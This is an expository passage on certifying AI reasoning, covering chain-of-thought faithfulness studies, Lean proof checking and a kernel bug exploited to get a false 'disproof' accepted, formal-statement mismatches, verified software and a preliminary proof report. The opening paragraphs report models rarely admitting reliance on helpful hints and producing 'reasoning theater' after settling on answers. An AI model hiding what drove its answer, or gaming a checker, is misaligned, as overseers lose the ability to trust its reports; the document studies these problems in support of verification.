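Models may be least likely to acknowledge hints that help them. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The experiment covered only one model and one kind of task, but the result is a bad sign for certification, because a helpful hint tends to produce a right answer and reviewers would then have little reason to suspect the trace.

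*Lie to Me* also describes a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training, although the test used only hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user. In a keyword analysis reported in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, models mentioned hints in 87.5% of the reasoning they wrote before answering, but in only 28.6% of their answers. A buyer who cares about faithfulness should therefore give reviewers the raw reasoning rather than a tidied explanation. Even then, a keyword shows only that the model mentioned the hint, not that it admitted relying on it.

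Other experiments test whether the reasoning affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text. If a model gives the same answer after someone corrupts its fourth step, either the answer didn't depend on that step or the model corrected the error. In 2026, researchers measuring models' internal activity found cases of what they called "reasoning theater", in which a model had settled on its answer early but kept writing out reasoning.

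An unfaithful trace can still be a sound argument. If it proves that a number is prime, the proof holds however the model came up with it. Faithfulness matters when a buyer wants to draw conclusions about traces that nobody has checked. If a model recalls stroke scores from similar patients and adds the scoring rules to the trace afterwards, even 50 sound traces don't show that it will apply the rules to an unusual patient.

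A hospital could learn more by changing the inputs. If it changes the patient's age in the earlier example from 58 to 80, the score should rise from 2 to 4. If the score stays at 2, the model isn't applying the age rule the way its trace describes. This test requires access to the model, but nobody has to judge individual steps. It can expose an unfaithful trace, though passing a few such tests doesn't prove a trace is faithful.

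### What a proof checker guarantees

When people or models can write an argument in a formal language, software can check every step. In Lean, a programming language built for this, a small program called the *kernel* checks the finished proof against a fixed set of logical rules. Authors also use automated tools called tactics to fill in routine steps. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, so a bug in a tactic doesn't let a false proof through.

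Lean would have rejected the step that dropped the condition, because cancelling x from both sides of the equation requires a proof that x isn't zero. Nobody could then complete a proof that 3 is the only solution. They could prove that every *nonzero* solution equals 3, but the theorem would then state the condition for any reader to see.

A crowd's vote can be wrong at any step, so its reliability falls as a trace gets longer, whereas a correct proof-checking kernel makes no mistakes at any length. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a proof that its AI model, Claude, wrote in 11 days. Lean checked all 13 million lines of the proof, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. A crowd would need an error rate below about one in 2.9 million per theorem to have a 99% chance of judging all of those theorems correctly, assuming independent errors.

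In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. The proof's Lean code is about 17 million lines long, too many for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit behind Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after the announcement. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that he didn't yet understand the proof, but that the computer was "way pickier than I am".

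The guarantee depends on the kernel having no relevant bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to get any statement accepted, even under the strictest recommended procedure. A separately written kernel called nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had another, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they fixed the bug one hour after the formal report.

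Running the faulty kernel a thousand times would have given the same wrong verdict each time, just as a thousand reviewers with the same misconception would. But once someone found the bug, the developers could fix it for everyone, and users could recheck their old proofs. Correcting a misconception among a thousand reviewers is much harder, and someone would have to pay people to recheck their old verdicts.

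### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

The Lean manual warns that the software can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement people had in mind. Its strictest procedure is meant for proofs that might be deceptive, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. The procedure works like this:

1. Someone trustworthy writes the statement in a separate file, without a proof.
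2. Software builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, so that the code can't tamper with the check.
3. A tool called comparator confirms that the submission proves the same statement, using the same definitions and no unapproved assumptions.
4. Several independently written kernels check the proof.

People then have to judge only the statement and the definitions behind it. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement fits on one line. Anthropic also used a comparator to confirm that the statement matched the version in Lean's main mathematical library. If a panel has a 5% chance of misjudging a statement, that risk doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

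Some statements are much harder to judge. Feng and colleagues give an example from linear algebra, a textbook result that applies to spaces over either the real or the complex numbers. The formal version in a published, expert-curated benchmark covered only the complex case, and experts later had to correct it. A kernel could accept a valid proof of the narrower version without any sign that the real case was missing, and other theorems might then build on that version.

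To measure how well models catch such mismatches, Feng and colleagues collected 460 pairs of informal and formal statements. Four experts in Lean and mathematics marked which phrases corresponded and where the meaning differed. The work took about eight person-months, or nearly three hours per pair at 160 hours a month. A second expert then reviewed each pair. The final annotations overlapped with the first versions by 81.9%, so even specialists changed a fair amount of one another's work.

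The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 47.8% on F1, the measure that combines missed defects and false alarms. It found every defect in 34.3% of the faulty statements, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. The scoring required models to locate each defect, so a model could lose marks even if it recognised that something was wrong. Still, models can't yet be relied on to certify a formal statement. Paid experts could be more useful checking these statements than voting on every step, because they would spend their time on the part that the proof checker can't judge.

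### Proofs about answers and programs

The same approach can work for some answers outside mathematics. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose that an AI system should return a machine-checkable proof with its answer. An authority publishes a rule as a formula a computer can evaluate, and the proof shows that the answer follows from the inputs under that rule. The paper demonstrates this for tax calculations, the behaviour of self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations.

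The stroke score would suit this method well. A proof could show that a 58-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes scores 2 under the published rules, and nobody would have to read the model's reasoning. The proof wouldn't show that the patient is 58, that his notes are accurate or that the rules predict strokes well. Avni and colleagues leave these problems out of scope, along with free-form prose. Someone would still have to take the patient's details from the doctor's notes, the step where the flawed trace went wrong.

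In software verification, much can depend on the choice of what to prove. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs covering 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude turned existing tests into mathematical specifications and proved that the code would not crash under the stated conditions. The proof checker Rocq verified the results. The work exposed bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

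A decoder that never crashes could still turn every picture upside down. Anthropic says the guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions named in each proof. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time on a particular type of processor, in a simplified model of Linux. Bugs can also lie outside the verified program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified compression program and finding a memory error in the Lean software that runs it.

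Knowing which rule to check can also make errors much easier to find. In a separate Anthropic test, Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by writing informal proofs that the code was correct. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that it found eight when it had to work out the rule the code should obey, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. In ordinary code review, supplying the rule raised the number found from 11 to 20. Reviewers of reasoning traces might likewise do better if asked a specific question, such as "Does this cover every value of x?", than if asked to pass or fail a step.

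People don't always have to write the specification for each case. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a translation of the 1,276 statements in a textbook on formal logic and programming. Software generated a correctness test for each statement, and models produced verified translations of 97% without help. This works because each translation can be checked against a formal original. Someone still has to decide what would count as a correct answer to a question in ordinary language, because there is no formal original to check it against.

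### Reporting what nobody has checked yet

Many research proofs still have no formal version, so a paper has to explain how far anyone has checked its proof. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (Liu, 2026) does this unusually well. Kac's walk scrambles an object's orientation in n-dimensional space by repeatedly rotating it by a random angle in the plane of two randomly chosen coordinate axes. According to the theorem, the number of steps needed to make the orientation almost completely random grows in proportion to n². The best earlier upper bound had an extra factor of log n.

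Liu developed the proof, which is more than 80 pages long, with OpenAI's Codex in about three days and spent roughly another day on repairs and checks. The August 2026 version sets out its verification status in detail:

- Liu checked the theorem's statement, the overall structure, the main reductions and the way the parts depend on each other.
- Computer calculations repeated the finite algebra where possible.
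- A collaborator used Claude Opus 5 for two further audits.
- Nobody had yet completed an independent line-by-line check of all the long technical arguments.

Liu treats agreement among AI agents as evidence that can guide further checking, not as a proof in itself. Liu calls the paper a preliminary proof report and promises to record corrections and the progress of human checking in later versions.

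This kind of record is more useful than a bare "approved" because readers know which parts need more work, but it isn't a certificate, since it gives no bound on the chance of an error. An operator could publish the same kind of record for a crowd's verdict, listing what each reviewer saw and whether anyone read the whole trace. For the equation x² = 3x, the record would show that all three steps had passed but nobody had read them together.
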